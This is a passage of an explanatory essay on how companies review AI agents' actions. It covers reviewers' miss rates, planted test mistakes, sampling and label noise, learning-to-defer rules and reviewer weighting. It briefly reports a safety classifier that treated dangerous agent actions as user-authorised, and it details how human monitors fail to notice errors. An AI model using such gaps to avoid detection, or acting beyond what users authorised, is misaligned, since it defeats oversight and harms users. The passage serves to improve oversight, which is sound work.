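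Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. When they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so a company can't rely on reviewers to say which of their labels are doubtful. Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time probably went into the repair.

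The company's budget covers 200 actions at two minutes each, but only 40 if a thorough review takes ten minutes. To find as many mistakes in total, the thorough reviews have to catch five times as large a share of the mistakes they see, unless the 40 actions are riskier than the rest.

A better display doesn't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy barely changed.

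A company can measure what its reviewers miss by planting known mistakes in the queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for AI developers and says that less than 0.01% of agent activity at these companies reaches dedicated human safety review. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, and the system must not carry them out even if a reviewer approves them.

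If reviewers check *n* randomly chosen actions and find no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n* when they recognise every wrong action, but about 3/(*ns*) when they recognise only a share *s*. With 1,000 checks, catching only 40% of wrong actions raises the limit from 0.3% to 0.75%.

False alarms make the estimated error rate too high. Suppose 0.4% of unflagged actions are wrong, and reviewers mistakenly reject 1% of acceptable ones. In a random sample of 1,000 unflagged actions, they will reject about ten acceptable actions and see about four wrong ones. Someone should therefore check each rejection again before the company counts it as an error.

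### Why selected actions get worse labels

Uncertainty sampling selects actions that are hard for the scoring model, and many of them are hard for people too. Uy (2026), in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*, points out that the method may therefore collect a larger share of wrong labels than random sampling.

Suppose reviewers mislabel 5% of clear actions and 30% of borderline ones, and a tenth of all actions are borderline. A random sample of 200 actions would then contain about 20 borderline ones and get about 15 wrong labels. If uncertainty sampling instead picks 160 borderline actions and 40 clear ones, about 50 of the labels would be wrong.

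The effect of wrong labels depends on where they fall as well as how many there are. A wrong label on a clear action usually has little effect because many similar actions are labelled correctly. A wrong label near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions can move that boundary, and the model then chooses its next questions in the wrong place. Methods that discard every model inconsistent with the labels, such as the search for the refund limit, are especially vulnerable. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) recommends keeping those models and treating each label as uncertain evidence.

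Hard items also take longer to label. In an experiment with photographs of similar-looking animals, *dopanim* (2024) found that people took almost a second longer on average to label images chosen by uncertainty sampling than images chosen at random. Uncertainty sampling still gave higher accuracy for the same number of labels, but a company pays reviewers for their time. If 300 chosen labels give the same accuracy as 400 random ones, but each takes three minutes instead of two, the chosen labels take 900 minutes and the random ones 800.

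Reviewers sometimes differ because more than one judgement is plausible, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that active learning should treat these differences differently from labelling errors. The company should keep every reviewer's label, not just the majority's, so that it can tell the two apart later. Disagreement among agents can help predict where people will differ, as the moderation experiments found.

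### Sending an action to whoever is more likely to be right

A system that defers to a person whenever it is uncertain does not account for how well that person will do. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, in which the system also learns from the person's strengths and weaknesses. Its example is a model that is poor at detecting a rare, unpigmented form of skin cancer. If the doctor is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction itself, despite its uncertainty.

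Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove the rule that minimises mistakes: defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. They also allow for a cost each time the system asks. If *p* is the chance that the system's decision is right, *h* the chance that the person's is right, *L* the loss from a mistake and *c* the cost of a review, a review is worthwhile when

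(*h* − *p*)*L* > *c*.

The earlier cost threshold is the special case in which the person is always right, so *h* = 1.

The table applies the rule to three made-up decisions. A review costs $2, and wrongly allowing or wrongly blocking an action costs $50.

| Decision | System right | Reviewer right | Expected saving | Saving minus cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the right customs code for a machine part? | 50% | 52% | $1.00 | −$1.00 |
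| Does this broken lamp qualify for a refund? | 85% | 98% | $6.50 | $4.50 |
| Does this invoice duplicate one of 20,000 others? | 95% | 80% | −$7.50 | −$9.50 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose the customs code first, since the system's confidence is 50%. But an ordinary reviewer would also be guessing, so the review would lose the company a dollar on average, and the label would be nearly useless for training. The lamp is a better use of the reviewer's time because they can look at the customer's photographs. If a customs specialist is right 95% of the time and costs $15, asking the specialist about the code saves $7.50 on average. Without a specialist, the company might delay the shipment or ask the manufacturer.

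To estimate *h*, the company needs past cases where it knows both the reviewer's decision and the right answer. These cases may come from planted mistakes, audits or customer complaints. Mozannar and Sontag use such cases to train the model and the deferral rule together. Training them together can help a simple model that can't learn every kind of case, because it can concentrate on the kinds that people handle badly.

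Madras and colleagues tested their method on data about patients and criminal defendants, using simulated decision-makers. In one test, the decision-maker had extra information but was unreliable for one group of people and less accurate than the model overall. The system learned to defer to the decision-maker less often for that group, and the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone.

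Anthropic's testers were so much worse than the classifier at spotting dangerous commands that under this rule they would rarely have received one. But users can have information the classifier lacks. According to Anthropic, when the earlier version of auto mode missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. A user who asked an agent to "clean up" a project knows whether that included deleting its history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

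### Repeated labels and reviewers of differing skill

Asking several reviewers about the same action reduces mistakes but uses up the budget. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

With three labels per action, the 200 reviews cover only 66 actions. The company can get the same accuracy with fewer reviews by asking two reviewers first and calling a third only if they disagree, which happens 32% of the time. That takes 2.32 labels per action on average, so the 200 reviews cover about 86 actions. The company can save more reviews by repeating only those labels that are surprising or have a lot at stake. Repeated labels help less if the reviewers all make the same mistake, which may happen when they see the same misleading screen.

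Some reviewers are much better than others. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The beginner group had only six people and the advanced group only seven, but the results suggest choosing reviewers for their knowledge of the subject rather than their familiarity with agents.

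A company can estimate each reviewer's skill without knowing the right answers if several reviewers label some of the same actions. *Robust Assignment of Labels for Active Learning with Sparse and Noisy Annotations* (2023) describes a standard method, the Dawid–Skene model, which gives each reviewer a separate error rate for each type of label. The calculation usually starts by treating the majority label as right and measuring how often each reviewer disagrees with it. It then gives more weight to the reliable reviewers, updates the probable labels, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much.

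When there are two possible labels and reviewers make mistakes independently, the vote of a reviewer who is right with probability *q* should have a weight of ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five reviewers like the second. The method can still fail if most reviewers share a mistake, because it then rates the few who are right as unreliable.

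Sending every hard action to the best reviewer would soon overload that person. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) recommends choosing the people most likely to label an item correctly while spreading the work among them. Suppose a senior reviewer is right on 98% of contracts and 95% of refunds, and a junior one on 70% and 93%. With equal numbers of each, giving the contracts to the senior reviewer and the refunds to the junior one makes 95.5% of the labels right, compared with 82.5% for the opposite assignment. The senior reviewer is better at both jobs, but by 28 percentage points on contracts and only 2 on refunds. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes how researchers have extended learning to defer to choices among several experts.

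### When labelling adds to the work

The amount of human review a system needs can depend on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

Choosing which items to label can also increase the total work. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audited a tool that helps hiring committees decide which CVs to read first. The committee labels a few CVs as relevant or irrelevant, and the tool sorts the rest. The tool's first version used uncertainty sampling to suggest the next CV to label.

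The researchers simulated the process with 300 synthetic CVs, half of them relevant. They measured what share of the CVs a committee had to read to find 95% of the relevant candidates, counting the labelled CVs as read.

| How the committee chose 120 CVs to label | Relevant CVs among the 120 | Share of the pile read |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 22 | 82% |
| Random, with equal numbers from each quality level | 60 | 69% |
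| No labels | – | 65% |

Finding 95% of the 150 relevant candidates means finding 143. After 120 labels chosen by uncertainty sampling, the committee has found 22 and needs 121 more. Even if the tool then ranks every remaining relevant CV first, the committee has to read 120 + 121 = 241 CVs, or 80% of the pile. With random labels, it has found 60 and needs 83 more, for a minimum of 203 CVs, or 68%. Both results were within 1.5 percentage points of these minimums, so better ranking could hardly have helped. Uncertainty sampling did worse because most of the CVs it selected for labeling were irrelevant ones that the committee could otherwise have skipped.

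The one benefit of uncertainty sampling was that it alone never dropped a relevant candidate, whereas random labelling missed 3% to 4% of the relevant CVs in a separate test set. Random labelling also stopped saving work somewhere beyond 80 labels. Mohammadi and colleagues changed the tool to suggest CVs from across the range of scores, and now advise committees to label about two dozen, then stop. No people took part in the simulation, and real CVs may be harder to sort.

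The result applies most directly when the people labelling actions must also find nearly all the wrong ones in a single batch, and wrong actions are common. Suppose a faulty update leaves half of an agent's 300 changes wrong, and the company wants to find 95% of the mistakes before customers do. Each acceptable change a reviewer labels to train the model then adds to the work, just as an irrelevant CV does.

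When wrong actions are rare, the comparison can reverse. In the running example, reviewers want to find 95 of the day's 100 wrong actions. If they start by labeling 120 random actions, they will find about one wrong action and have to review at least 214 actions in total. If they choose the 120 by uncertainty instead and find five wrong actions, they have to review at least 210. The difference is small, and in practice the total will depend far more on how well the model ranks the other 9,880 actions.

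The company can also keep its scoring model, whereas the CV tool discards its model at the end of each session. So labels that take more time than they save today may still save time overall over the following weeks, as long as the agents and their mistakes don't change too much.
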